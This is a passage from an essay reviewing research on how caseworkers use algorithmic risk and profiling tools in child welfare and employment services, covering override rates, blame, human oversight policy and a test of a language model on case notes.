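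The overall share of reports that staff investigated did not rise after the county introduced the tool, so the tool probably did not lead them to investigate much more. But this does not show that the tool made anyone less defensive, because the county had also changed other rules, such as the age below which a child's family automatically received a preliminary visit.

### Blame for a wrong score

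A software fault in Allegheny County's screening tool sometimes gave staff the wrong score for more than two years, as the county confirmed in the Associated Press' *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022). Staff did not know about the fault, so they could not have feared blame for it at the time. Later research reflected well on them, and the county cites it as evidence that they do not rely on the tool too much.

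The Allegheny fault did not lead to a search for someone to blame, perhaps because it became public through research into past decisions, which gave people time to identify the cause. Elish expects moral crumple zones to form soon after a highly publicised accident. Elish gives the example of the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the mid-1980s. After a technician typed certain commands too quickly, the screen wrongly showed that the machine had not delivered a dose, so the technician gave another. By the time the accidents became public, months of enquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

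Things might have turned out differently if the fault had changed a score of 19 to a 6, a supervisor had closed the report, and the child had been badly hurt the same week. County officials told the Associated Press that social workers are ultimately responsible for deciding which families to investigate, because they can override the tool. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, also describes the tool as supporting professional judgement without replacing it.

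On this view, the supervisor would have been responsible for the decision without knowing that the score was wrong or how the model had calculated it. Bruce Noel, who oversees the call screeners, also told the Associated Press that the screening team did not have much input into the design. The supervisor could still have read the family's records, as many staff evidently did, and so had some control. But the right to override a score is much less useful to someone who cannot tell that the software has failed.

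### Who took the blame for the Dutch benefits scandal?

Benefits officers can be publicly blamed for paying people who were not entitled to money, or for accusing people who were entitled to it. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded large repayments. Its risk model used nationality.

*More than a digital system* (Giest and Klievink, 2022) draws on legal and public documents about the case. It finds that the organisation's structure changed gradually while the officials' work changed radically, which led to faulty decisions about the benefit. It explains how the jobs changed, but not what individual officials feared.

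Most of the public blame went to people above the caseworkers. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded that the benefits office had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and that lawmakers and the courts shared responsibility. The government resigned the following month.

Some officials had known something was wrong. In 2017 a legal adviser in the benefits office warned managers that the office had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them, but the managers did not follow the advice. Frontline officials also had little room to be lenient. The office demanded back a whole year's benefit over small errors because it believed the law required this, and the country's highest administrative court supported that reading until 2019. An official who thought a demand was unfair would have had to challenge the office's managers and its reading of the law, as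 well as any risk score.

The scandal does not fit Elish's pattern well. Frontline officials had limited control, but most of the public blame fell on others, and the technology's reputation suffered. The committee also reported years after the first wrong decisions, when it was easier to look beyond the officials who had handled the files. However, the government's resignation is weak evidence about what happened inside the tax authority, where managers may still have blamed individual caseworkers.

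Giest and Klievink also studied Michigan, where an automated system called MiDAS took over detecting unemployment benefit fraud. The unemployment agency let go about a third of the staff who dealt directly with citizens. After criticism, it had to create new jobs to oversee the system. Replacing caseworkers this way leaves fewer people near the decision, which may make it harder to blame anyone but the agency.

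### Can a score protect the caseworker who follows it?

If a decision turns out badly, a supervisor who followed the score can say that the county's own tool recommended it. This protection is closely related to the fear of a reprimand, because anything that makes it risky to depart from a score also makes it safer to follow one.

Allegheny County's rules have given staff some reason to follow the tool, since a supervisor who accepted the high-risk default did not have to write an explanation. In 2019, the county's default to close low-risk reports applied only if the score was below 11 and every child was at least 12 years old. The county has since widened that default, so staff can now close more reports on the tool's recommendation.

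There is little direct evidence that staff want this protection. One supervisor told Kawakami and colleagues that they had been unsure about a report, then saw a high score and decided it should "definitely" go for investigation. The score seems to have made this supervisor more confident, which is different from providing an excuse. Better evidence comes from the staff who followed high scores they disagreed with so that nobody could accuse them of ignoring the tool. One screener suspected that supervisors sided with the score to "align with directives from administration", but was guessing at their motives. The Danish caseworkers who imagined showing AI advice to their managers wanted it to help them win an argument, not to protect them from blame.

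The early figures also suggest that fear of blame had a limited effect. Under the first version of the tool, staff closed 39 percent of the reports with mandatory scores and investigated 31 percent of those with low scores. If they had mainly wanted to protect themselves from blame, they would probably have followed the tool more often in both groups. But the default to close low-risk reports was only introduced in November 2018, so a low score offered less protection then than it may now.

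A caseworker can use a score as a defence against blame only with people who know about it and accept it as a reason. Managers can see the score, but investigators, families and families' lawyers cannot. Robin Frank, a lawyer who defends parents in Pittsburgh, told the Associated Press that a judge once demanded to know a family's score. The county resisted, saying it did not want the score to influence the case. A supervisor would find it hard to defend a decision in court with a score the county will not disclose. Even with managers, the score would be only a partial defence, because the county considers staff responsible for decisions they had the power to override.

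## Do caseworkers feel that the decision is theirs?

Caseworkers often feel that the decision is only partly theirs. They or their supervisors are usually allowed to depart from a tool's recommendation, but doing so can take time they don't have or draw unwanted attention. Even caseworkers who can freely reject a recommendation may change little for the client if a judge makes the final decision or the agency can't pay for the help the client needs.

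A caseworker's authority over a decision can mean three things:

- Formal authority is the right to make the decision. Whoever has it signs the file.
- Practical authority is the ability to depart from the tool at a bearable cost, whether in time, paperwork or trouble with managers.
- Control over outcomes is the ability to change what happens to the client.

Formal authority is the easiest kind to establish because an agency's rules state who has it. Practical authority is closer to what advocates of human oversight want. According to *Rethinking the Loop*, a 2025 report on AI in public benefits by the Center for Democracy & Technology and Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, oversight in theory means that the overseer has "actual power to intercede". Caseworkers who have the right to intercede but no time to do so would not have that power.

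### Who opens the score?

In child welfare screening, the person who talks to the caller often doesn't make the decision. Farley, Loper and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Agencies*, examined screening tools at two US county agencies. They conducted 26 interviews with caseworkers, supervisors and leaders, watched staff use the tools on seven occasions and reviewed 21 documents. They then discussed their early findings in 11 focus groups with 39 people, including some who had developed or evaluated the tools.

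Participants described a process much like Douglas County's. A supervisor opened the tool's output in a team meeting. The team discussed the report and the family's history at length, compared them with the tool's prediction and made a decision as a group. The decision did not have to match the prediction.

A caseworker in such a meeting has a say in the decision but does not make it alone. If the team closes a report that the caseworker wanted to investigate, colleagues have overruled the caseworker, whatever the score was. The supervisor also controls access to the score, which may strengthen the supervisor's position in a disagreement.

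Staff, especially supervisors, valued the tool for the information and accountability it provided, though a caseworker might experience that accountability as a check on their own judgement. Staff also said that they had a limited understanding of the tool, that it was hard to use in a group, and that its predictions did not always fit the report or the law. The law requires some investigations, such as those into reports of abuse in Pennsylvania, regardless of the team's view or the tool's score.

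In *Implementing Algorithmic Decision-Making Tools in Child Welfare Systems*, Gibbs, Loper and colleagues (2024) report that views of the tools' usefulness depended partly on people's roles, and on local policy, internal communication and how the agency had introduced the tool. Interviewing only supervisors could therefore give a misleading picture of how much authority caseworkers feel they have.

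### Decisions that belong to a judge

Some limits on caseworkers' authority come from the courts and the state rather than from software. In Wisconsin, judges decide whether children in care return to their parents or can be adopted, and they may reject caseworkers' recommendations. The agency that Saxena and Guha studied took over cases only after state investigators had confirmed abuse, so its staff had not made the first major decision about the family.

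The supply of foster homes also limited what caseworkers could decide. Caseworkers who changed CANS scores to match the available homes had considerable practical authority over the tool, since they could often get the recommendation they wanted. But they had little control over where the child would live, and a more accurate tool or a stronger right to override it would not have made more homes available.

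Saxena and Guha analyse laws, procedures and other organisational constraints separately from the algorithm and caseworkers' discretion. Interviewers could usefully make the same distinction. A caseworker who says "it isn't my decision" may mean that it rests with the software, a supervisor or a judge, or that it depends on a waiting list, and only some of these problems involve the tool.

### Why Polish counsellors rarely changed a profile

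Polish job centres kept unusually direct evidence of how often staff departed from a tool's proposals. From 2014 to 2019 they used software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles. A counsellor entered answers to 16 questions, and the software filled in eight more from existing records. It then added up points and proposed a profile.

People in profile II could apply for the widest range of help. Those in profile III, about a third of the unemployed, lost access to most of it and could not appeal. The counsellor could change the proposed profile, and so formally made the final decision.

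Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that 49.3 percent of counsellors had changed a profile at least once, but they had changed only 0.58 percent of all profiles. In 2014 the average was 234 unemployed people per counsellor, so that rate amounts to one or two changes per caseload. A later estimate was higher, but still below 4 percent.

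To change a profile, caseworkers had to write a justification, which took time. The software also displayed a highlighted warning that it recorded every change, and the ministry could check these records.

In December 2014 the average profiling interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to answer. In 2015, 69 percent of interviews took four minutes or less. A counsellor could hardly learn enough in that time to be confident that the software was wrong.

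Some counsellors also had reasons to accept the result. One considered profile III "a big plus" because the visits were short and left more time for people she could help. Counsellors in her office sometimes met people with this profile only twice a year. She may have agreed with the profiles, found them convenient, or both.

The ministry's handbook also listed a mismatch between a person's attitude and their answers as a reason for counsellors to change a profile. This encouraged counsellors to use their authority to catch dishonest jobseekers as well as to protect people from a crude questionnaire.

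### The choices that the override rate missed

Polish counsellors made many of their most important choices before the software proposed anything. They followed advice to hide the list of possible answers from jobseekers, so the counsellors had to choose which answer matched what each person said. For example, if someone was willing to work abroad only for good pay, the counsellor had to decide whether this counted as being ready to go abroad.

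Homelessness was harder to record. The question about obstacles to finding work had 22 answers, but neither homelessness nor a criminal record was among them. One counsellor ticked "too much competition" when a homeless person's only problem seemed to be the lack of an address. Another asked about related problems that were on the list, such as poor health. Some counsellors made sure a homeless person ended up in profile III whatever the software calculated.

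These counsellors had more influence than an override rate of 0.58 percent suggests. But they may not have known how many points each answer was worth, because the ministry kept the formula secret until a court ruled against it in 2016. Jobseekers could not see what the counsellor had ticked, so they could not correct a mistake. A favourable profile did not guarantee help, because job centres lacked the money to offer programmes to everyone who qualified.

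In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) used interviews, documents and statistics to examine why counsellors who were critical of the algorithm seldom corrected it. They found that policy and the way the work was organised both contributed, and that some counsellors worked around the tool without openly overriding it.

*How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025), a later paper on the Polish tool, adds factors related to the profession and the technology. Earlier research had focused on the mental habits that lead people to rely too much on machines. If working conditions matter as much as Sztandar-Sztanderska argues, training counsellors to be more sceptical will achieve little while they have five minutes per person and a ministry checks their changes.

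### Does a low override rate mean agreement?

Caseworkers who rarely override a tool may agree with it, lack the time to disagree, or find disagreeing too risky. They may also have already got the result they wanted by choosing which answers to enter.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Staff agree with the tool | They record their own judgement before seeing the output, and the two usually match |
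| Staff lack time | Overrides become more common when caseloads fall, although the rules stay the same |
| Staff lack power | Overrides become more common when managers stop monitoring them, although caseloads and paperwork stay the same |
| Staff influence the result earlier | They change answers and run the tool again, or totals cluster just past a threshold |

Agreement with the algorithm cannot fully explain why counsellors in Poland did not override it more often, because they criticised it in interviews and some worked around it. Lack of time and lack of power are harder to separate, because writing a justification takes time and also creates a record for the ministry. Abolishing the justification would remove both obstacles. A better experiment would keep it everywhere but stop the ministry from seeing it in half the job centres, chosen at random. If overrides rose only in those centres,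 fear of scrutiny would be the likely reason.

Asking caseworkers to record their judgement before they see the tool's recommendation can still mislead researchers. Call screeners in Allegheny County learned to guess the score before they ran the tool, and staff who can do that might write down what they expect it to recommend rather than their own view. Researchers would also need to ask them for the reasons behind their judgement.

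Staff who often override a tool may still not feel free to decide. Supervisors in Allegheny often rejected mandatory screen-ins, but some said managers were watching how often they did so.

### When Swedish caseworkers departed from the tool

Giving caseworkers more authority does not necessarily improve decisions. In *Prediction versus Discretion*, Rambjer (2025) compared what caseworkers at Sweden's public employment service did in 2022 with what would have happened if they had always followed the agency's tool. The data covered 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers.

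The tool used 26 pieces of information to predict whether a jobseeker would find work within six months. It then recommended that the person search independently, get job search assistance from a private company, or receive intensive support such as training. Caseworkers saw the recommendation but not the score behind it. They could correct the information and run the tool again.

Their freedom to depart from the recommendation depended on what they wanted to do instead.

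| The tool recommended | The caseworker preferred | What the rules required |
|---|---|---|
| Job search assistance | Independent search or intensive support | A recorded reason; the service strongly advised against this |
| Independent search or intensive support | Job search assistance | Approval from a committee |
| Independent search | Intensive support | No special approval |
| Intensive support | Independent search | No special approval |

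Caseworkers had little control over what happened after the decision. Private companies and jobseekers chose the activities in job search assistance, and a separate unit checked whether people were looking for work. The jobseeker would usually see a different caseworker at the next meeting, so the first caseworker might never learn whether the decision had been a good one.

Caseworkers recorded 3,161 reasons for departing from a recommendation of job search assistance, and wrote 86 percent of them in their own words. This number can't be used to calculate an overall override rate, because caseworkers did not have to give a reason for the other kinds of departure.

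### Need and benefit

Rambjer judged the decisions by two standards, because the employment service wanted both to help the people most at risk of long-term unemployment and to get as many people as possible into work. These aims can conflict. Suppose one jobseeker has a 10 percent chance of finding work without a programme and a 12 percent chance with one, while another has a 40 percent chance without it and a 55 percent chance with it. The first is in greater need, but the second would benefit more. A tool that only predicts who will struggle without the programme will choose the first, so a caseworker who chooses the second may have a good reason.

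Jobseekers booked a time slot without knowing whom they would meet, so they were matched with caseworkers largely at random. Rambjer could therefore compare caseworkers who had dealt with similar people. On average, the caseworkers did worse than the tool by both standards.

To measure need, Rambjer looked at people whom caseworkers left to look for work on their own. If caseworkers are good at judging who can manage alone, many of these people should get jobs. Their employment rate was 1.3 percentage points lower than it would have been under the tool's recommendations. Only 20 percent of caseworkers did better than the tool on this measure. Jobseekers whose caseworkers went against the tool's recommendations more often were also less likely to find work overall.

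Poor prediction seems to be only part of the explanation. When caseworkers decided against job search assistance for jobseekers they thought had a good chance of finding work, those jobseekers did better than a random selection would have. Rambjer concludes that caseworkers probably had other aims as well. For example, they were supposed to consider jobseekers' wishes, and someone who strongly opposed a programme might have persuaded them not to assign it.

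The tool also recommended programmes to immigrants more often than their chances of finding work justified. Caseworkers partly corrected this by sending more Swedish-born people to programmes. This made the treatment of the two groups more equal, but it lowered employment among Swedish-born jobseekers and did not change it among immigrants.

The tool that outperformed the caseworkers classified only 68 percent of outcomes correctly, compared with 57 percent for random classification, and relied heavily on information about people's postcodes. The employment service updated it in April 2023 because it performed poorly.

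The data used in the comparison did not record every decision directly, so Rambjer inferred many of them from whether a programme began within three months. If a caseworker followed a recommendation for intensive support but the programme started later than that, the case could count as a departure from the recommendation. Some apparent uses of discretion may therefore have been delays that the caseworker could not control.

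Rambjer also did not ask caseworkers how they felt about their decisions. Those who departed from the tool most often may have felt most in charge, but on average their jobseekers were less likely to find work.

### The last word in Austria

Austrian employment counsellors who did not yet have a predictive tool wanted to keep the final decision if they were given one. For *The taming of sociodigital anticipations*, Zenkl interviewed 23 employees of the Austrian employment service, AMS, between August and October 2023. Seventeen worked on the front line, and the other six were managers who had previously worked directly with clients. Branch managers nominated the interviewees, so the group may have been more interested in technology than their colleagues.

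AMS had stopped an algorithm for sorting jobseekers after a trial in 2020, and most interviewees mentioned the public dispute about it. When they talked about AI at work, they mainly described what they expected, not what they had experienced.

Many caseworkers already felt they had lost some of their authority to ordinary software. "I am a living form field now, so to speak," one experienced counsellor said. Another estimated that 80 percent of the job was looking at IT systems, CVs and reports, and 20 percent was talking to the client. Rotterdam's work coaches gave similar estimates. Even without a risk score, existing systems left less room for judgement because they required clear categories and constant documentation.

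Even so, the counsellors hoped AI would take over paperwork and suggest options, so that they could spend more time with clients. Zenkl calls this "taming", by which he means imagining an uncertain technology in a form that solves present problems and still requires the counsellor. The counsellors broadly agreed that people should make the final decisions about jobs and training.

Zenkl points out that the counsellors hoped to gain independence by relying on more technology. One wanted to "get a decision" from the system and then explain it to the client, which would leave more time for the conversation but might give the counsellor less say in the decision. Another feared that people would eventually "just rely on a system and take the convenient route".

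These counsellors expected to keep their formal authority but were less sure they would continue to use it. They mostly took for granted the policies that required them to push people towards work. An assistant that filled in forms might give them more time with each client but would not by itself give them more say over those policies.

### Does human oversight protect clients or the tool?

Governments often promise that a person will check what an algorithm recommends. The EU's data protection law and its AI Act both have provisions on human oversight, but Levitina (2024) argues in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that they don't cover the quality of that oversight in enough detail.

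Green (2022) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that people are often unable to provide the oversight these policies require. The policies can then make a flawed tool seem acceptable, because the agency can say that a person makes the final decision. The agency and the company that sold the tool may also escape responsibility for the harm it does.

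The Polish case fits this objection well. Counsellors formally had the final say, but the ministry discouraged them from using it and gave them only minutes for each person. The Swedish case also supports the objection, since caseworkers departed from the tool but on average made the results worse.

Allegheny County's staff corrected errors when a software fault made some scores too low, which is good evidence that people can oversee an algorithm in at least some conditions. The Polish counsellors failed to correct their tool, but they had far less time for each person than Allegheny's screeners had for each report, which could explain the difference.

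The reply does not fully answer the second part of Green's objection. An agency may find it easier to keep a flawed tool if its staff quietly correct the worst mistakes.

Keeping an imperfect tool may be right if staff make better decisions with it than without it. In the Colorado trial by Grimon and Mills, children had fewer hospital admissions for injuries when their screening teams had access to a score. Withdrawing a tool like that because people cannot catch all its errors could do more harm than keeping it.

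Green would require an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that evidence supports the proposed form of human oversight. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the agency's plan democratically.

This would put the burden of proof on the agency rather than the caseworker. But an agency could test its oversight with light caseloads and then double them after the tool is approved. If working conditions shape oversight as much as Sztandar-Sztanderska argues, the original evidence would no longer apply, and the agency would have to retest whether staff could catch the tool's mistakes.

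## What kind of tool do caseworkers ask for?

Caseworkers mostly ask for tools that help them understand a case and explain their decisions to others. Call screeners in Allegheny County wanted to know what had raised a family's score and to correct the score when it counted the wrong people. Child welfare staff in Wisconsin liked a scoring system that structured their discussions and made no prediction. Language models might meet some of these wishes, since they can search and summarise case notes. However, the tools caseworkers want may not suit the families whose cases they handle.

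### Ten ideas for changing the Allegheny score

In *Why Do I Care What's Similar?* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues also asked nine call screeners and three supervisors how they would improve the risk score, during visits to Allegheny County in July 2021. They brought three ideas to the first visit and added seven for the second, after hearing what frustrated staff. Not everyone discussed every idea, because the interviews took place during working hours. The researchers asked whether seven of the ten ideas would be useful.

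| Idea | What staff would see or do | Reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Control over the calculation | Remove or add people and facts, then see a new score | All eight who discussed it expected it to help |
| Facts the screener may have missed | A prompt when the screener and the score disagree | Six of seven found it at least somewhat helpful |
| Facts the tool used and ignored | The main facts behind the score, beside others a screener might know | Six of eight found it helpful |
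| Similar past cases | What happened in the three most similar cases | Six of nine found it at least somewhat useful |
| Feedback | How the screener's own past cases turned out | Four of six expected it to be at least somewhat helpful |
| Warning about unusual cases | A notice that the case differs from past ones, with reasons | More popular than the curve below |
| Range of uncertainty | A curve showing how far the outcome might differ from the score | Most found the sketch unhelpful |

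Staff liked the idea of controlling the calculation because the rules made them include relatives who had no part in the child's life, and even relatives who had died. One supervisor asked how to balance a father's jail sentence from ten years ago against his productive life now.

Staff recognised, as the county had, that screeners might misuse this kind of control. Two screeners suggested showing the supervisor both the original and adjusted scores, and a supervisor proposed a box where staff would have to justify each change.

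These safeguards would make changes visible, but the adjusted score might still mislead. Suppose a report scores 18 with the father included and 9 without him. If he lives far away and never sees the child, the 9 may be fairer. But if the screener removed him because he sounded reasonable on the phone, the 9 partly reflects the screener's opinion. The score can correct a screener's mistake only if it is at least partly independent of the screener. Kawakami and colleagues recognise this problem and leave open how much control staff should have. The model was also trained on reports that listed all the relatives, so its estimates might be less accurate for reports that leave some out.

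### What staff wanted explained

Staff wanted to know which facts the model used and how much each one counted. One supervisor asked how the score treated a family on public assistance compared with one earning over $100,000. The supervisor would have learned from even a basic explanation that the model no longer used benefit records.

One of the sketches showed screeners that this was the mother's fourth referral. A screener replied that the number meant little without the reports themselves, which might all concern the same incident. Another supervisor, however, thought a list of the main facts would help justify an override, because it would show whether the score depended on something irrelevant.

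Kawakami and colleagues cite experiments in which people who saw an explanation relied more on an algorithm, even when it made large errors. The Allegheny staff judged sketches, so their answers show what they thought would help but not whether it would improve their decisions.

Staff found uncertainty easier to understand when it had a concrete cause. Two supervisors said they would read only the curve's peak, and a screener expected the curve to be confusing, but several staff liked the idea of a warning about missing information. One screener remembered a child with serious behavioural health problems whose score was low because another county had provided the treatment. Staff investigated anyway. A warning would have helped only if the software could detect that records existed elsewhere, and a child with missing records can look the same as a child with no history.

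The strongest objection was to the idea of showing similar past cases. "Why do I care what's similar? It's not this case," a supervisor said. Others worried that past bias would influence new decisions. As the researchers point out, though, the risk score also relies on comparing families with past cases. Anyone who rejects all such comparisons therefore has a reason to reject the score too. One screener, however, wanted past outcomes to back up recommendations. The Danish caseworkers in Flügge and colleagues' study similarly wanted statistics to help them persuade managers and clients.

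### Feedback without surveillance

Staff disagreed about whether they should learn how their cases turned out. One supervisor had no interest in a case once it left the call centre. One screener kept a list of cases to look up out of curiosity, and another wanted to turn the results into a contest. A third screener hoped feedback would help with personal growth.

Some feared that managers would use the results against them, even though the researchers had asked them to imagine feedback that nobody else could see. Their fear is understandable because managers were already counting overrides. A supervisor also pointed out that staff heard mostly about their mistakes, and that feedback could include what they had done well.

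It was also unclear what counted as a good decision. A screener said that removing a child is usually the harshest thing the agency does, but is a good outcome in a severe case. A supervisor suggested counting only removals and new reports in the first 90 days, because later ones may have causes that nobody could have foreseen, such as a mother's death. A shorter period would be fairer to screeners, but it would miss harm that develops more slowly, which is part of what the county wanted the tool to predict.

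None of these ideas would change what the tool predicts. All five people the researchers asked agreed that the score measured a different kind of risk from the one they judged. One screener gave the example of a parent who uses mental health services. The tool might treat this as a sign of risk, while the screener might be reassured that the parent was getting help. Kawakami and colleagues conclude that a better interface may achieve little until designers and staff agree on what the tool should predict.

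### What should a job centre predict?

The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers take a stand on algorithm design for job centers* describes a 2020 study by Naja Holten Møller, Irina Shklovski and Thomas Hildebrandt that raised the same question about unemployment. At the time, Denmark's national labour market agency was using its tool for predicting long-term unemployment, and computer scientists were trying to build a similar one from Gladsaxe's records.

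Caseworkers in the study worried about how a prediction would affect their judgement, particularly of vulnerable clients. Møller argued that caseworkers could often tell for themselves who was likely to be unemployed for a long time, because they had met the person. When the national agency later interviewed caseworkers in 2021, some thought so too.

The researchers questioned whether a job was always the right goal. They suggested that clarifying time frames quickly might be better for the most vulnerable people. They also wanted algorithms to help improve the paths people take through the job centre, rather than predict each person's risk.

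A client who has been ill for two years might be waiting to find out whether the centre considers her able to work. Her caseworker already expects her to be unemployed in six months. An estimate of how long such assessments take, and where they usually get stuck, could help the caseworker plan and tell the client roughly when to expect an answer. It would also direct attention to the centre's delays instead of the client's age or background.

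This goal also has risks, since a centre that measured itself by speed might rush a difficult assessment. Many newly unemployed people do simply want a job. University of Copenhagen quotes Møller but none of the caseworkers, so it is unclear how many shared the researchers' preference. Møller wanted caseworkers to have real influence over an algorithm's goals, and admitted this would be difficult and take time.

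### Seven scores and no prediction

The Wisconsin agency whose caseworkers altered scores on the CANS assessment had also built a tool that the caseworkers liked. Saxena and Guha describe this tool, called 7ei, short for "seven essential ingredients". The agency built it because program directors worried that only some teams practised trauma-informed care, which means looking for the effects of past trauma behind a person's behaviour. In 7ei, a team discusses the family and scores seven areas.

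| Area | What the team considers |
|---|---|
| Prevalence | What traumatic experiences the child has had |
| Impact | How these experiences make it harder for the child to function |
| Perspective shift | Whether caregivers understand how trauma affects the child's behaviour |
| Regulation | What triggers severe distress, and what to do about it |
| Relationships | Whether the child is forming strong relationships |
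| Reason to be | The child's sense of identity, purpose and belonging |
| Caregiver capacity | Whether caregivers understand their role and have people to support them |

The agency tracks the scores over time. If a child's score for regulation falls, for instance, the team consults a clinical supervisor and agrees on what to do next. The agency also links the scores to case notes, so program directors can see why a team gave a score. Unlike a risk score, which ranks families by what might happen to them, 7ei shows a team where one family's case is getting better or worse.

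Staff liked 7ei because it matched how they had learned to work. One supervisor said the tool refocused discussions when they wandered and helped the team connect a child's past trauma with current problems. About three-quarters of the 20 people interviewed said all their decisions started from 7ei. Its scores also do not determine a foster parent's pay, which removes one of the main reasons staff had for altering CANS scores.

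The tool required a lot of work from the agency. Staff received ongoing training in trauma-informed care, and caseworkers could consult a clinical supervisor, a caregiver support specialist, a program administrator and an outside expert, Bruce Perry. Experienced colleagues joined special meetings to advise frontline staff. The agency trained only one person on each team, usually a supervisor or a consultant, to score the seven areas, so that the others could concentrate on the discussion.

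So it is hard to know how much the tool itself contributed. New caseworkers might have benefited just as much from regular meetings with experienced colleagues and a list of seven topics on paper. Saxena and Guha say 7ei led to better outcomes, but they relied on observation and interviews and did not compare families with and without it. Many of the interviewees were supervisors, who also used the scores to monitor cases, so they may have had more reason than frontline staff to like the tool.

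Staff also described what 7ei could not do. A family might complete treatment and make the home safe, but the district attorney's office could still oppose the child's return because of the parents' past. Federal law also requires states to begin ending parents' rights once a child has spent 15 of the last 22 months in foster care, even if the family has made progress on the seven areas. A program director added that home visits depend on asking the right questions, but that the agency could hire only new graduates. The researchers warn that staff may abandon 7ei if it too often makes no difference to the decision.

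*A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* argues that designers have to consider an agency's procedures as well as its caseworkers' discretion. For example, another tool at the same agency assesses foster children's risk of sex trafficking and refers cases to a specialist team. The team received many more cases but no extra staff or money, so the children who most needed its help got too little attention.

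### Can a language model keep track of a case?

Caseworkers often ask for tools that help with text. Danish caseworkers wanted help understanding medical records, and Austrian employment counsellors hoped AI would take over paperwork. Homelessness caseworkers in earlier design sessions wanted tools to help them use the information in case notes, according to *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026).

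Moon and colleagues tested a language model on notes from a large Canadian child welfare agency, which was concerned that some families stayed involved with it for too long. The 52,748 notes covered 720 families who received services between January 2022 and June 2025, or about 73 notes per family. Most families also had a service plan, which caseworkers draw up with them to list activities such as a father learning to control his anger.

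The researchers gave the model one note and one activity at a time. It had to summarise the note, then judge, yes or no, whether the family was completing or working on the activity. They ran the model on local computers to protect the families' privacy. One researcher then read 6,031 notes from 100 of the families and labelled them by hand, consulting two colleagues from the agency about the difficult ones.

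| Length of case | Model agreed with the researcher | Irrelevant notes it marked as relevant | Relevant notes it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–145 days | 80.4% | 26.5% | 13.5% |
| 146–232 days | 78.2% | 32.4% | 13.5% |
| 233–387 days | 72.7% | 47.0% | 14.6% |
| 388–840 days | 73.0% | 38.2% | 13.4% |

The model missed about the same share of relevant notes whatever the length of the case, but it wrongly marked many more notes as relevant in long cases, which the agency most wanted to understand.

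These errors could hide the problem the agency was looking for. Suppose a case of 233 to 387 days has 100 notes, half of them relevant to the plan. At the error rates in the table, the model would mark about 66 as relevant. If the family's problems then changed so much that only 20 of the next 100 notes were relevant, the model would still mark about 55. The caseworker would see only a slight drop, even though the plan no longer fit the case.

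Plans did go out of date in this way. In the longest cases, new problems arose, such as a parent's arrest or drug use, and fewer notes in the second half of the case concerned the planned activities. The agency staff on the research team suggested that a model could prompt caseworkers to revisit the plan when this happened. Such a prompt might be more useful than a risk score, because the caseworker could act on it immediately.

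### Which errors would a better model fix?

The researchers used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, a small model that Meta released in 2024, so its error rates are weak evidence of what current models can do, but the reasons for the errors are more informative.

A stronger model would probably fix some of the errors. The model did not recognise that a hospital's acronym or "Form 1", a term used in mental health care, could mean a parent was getting treatment. It also interpreted phrases such as "support system" too broadly.

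Other errors occurred because the researchers had replaced people's names with general labels, so the model often could not identify which parent had done something. An agency using a model on its own records could leave the names in, but would then need even stricter privacy protections for families.

In the hardest cases, it was unclear what counted as progress. Under one plan, the agency would help separated parents work with a mediator. The parents kept fighting, and the caseworker reluctantly ended up arranging visits between them. A manager might not count this as progress, because mediating was not the caseworker's job. But the agency's staff acknowledged that caseworkers often do such things to build trust with families. A better model could describe this disagreement but not settle it, because the agency has to decide what counts as progress.

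### Who checks the summary?

No caseworker used the Canadian model in daily work, and the researchers did not measure whether it would save time. In the 100 cases they labelled, the shortest cases had about 21 notes each and the longest had about 124. At roughly 240 words a note, a caseworker taking over one of the longest cases would have about 30,000 words to read. A summary would therefore save the most time in the longest cases, but those are also the cases where checking it against the file takes longest.

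If a summary lists the notes it is based on, a caseworker can check whether those notes support it. But to find out what the summary left out, the caseworker has to read the rest of the file. So a busy caseworker will probably catch more false statements than omissions, although an omission could be just as serious if it concerned a threat to a child.

Drafting and transcription raise a further problem because the text becomes part of the record. Colleagues may later treat a sentence in a note as something the caseworker saw or heard, even if a model wrote it. A caseworker who checks the draft a week later may no longer remember enough to correct it. Transcripts would be easier to check if the agency kept the recordings, but families might speak less freely if they knew the agency was keeping them.

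Moon and colleagues argue that developers should have to justify a tool's effects and harms. They also warn that contracts with private suppliers can make it hard for staff to find out how a model works. A caseworker who signs a drafted note would probably be the first to answer for it, just as Allegheny County holds its staff responsible for decisions made with the risk score. That would be fair only if the agency gave caseworkers time to check drafts and let them decline to use one. If managers raised caseloads because notes took less time to write, caseworkers would have less time to catch mistakes.

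A current language model could also easily hold the kind of conversation about a score that Allegheny staff imagined in 2021. They wanted to ask where the data came from, what was unusual about a case and how a family's score had changed over time. Without access to the records and the calculation behind the score, though, the model might give a convincing explanation that did not reflect how the software produced the number.

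### Would families ask for the same things?

No families took part in the Allegheny design interviews, and the 7ei meetings were designed for staff. Tools that caseworkers like may therefore make their work easier without helping parents and children much.

Research with affected families suggests that they would raise different questions. Moon and colleagues report that participants in earlier design workshops criticised child welfare algorithms for focusing on families' problems and ignoring their strengths. In one series of seven workshops, researchers asked 35 people who had been affected by the system or worked in it whether agencies should use predictive models at all. In the Allegheny interviews, researchers asked how to improve an existing tool, which made participants less likely to propose getting rid of it.

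On some points, parents and caseworkers probably want the same thing. A mother whose score is high because of an absent father's record would presumably be glad if a screener could remove him. Saxena and Guha cite research that describes families in Allegheny as "risky by association", partly because the tool combines scores for a whole household. But a screener who can remove people and facts can also add them, and the mother would not know. The staff's proposed safeguards would let a supervisor, but not the family, check the change.

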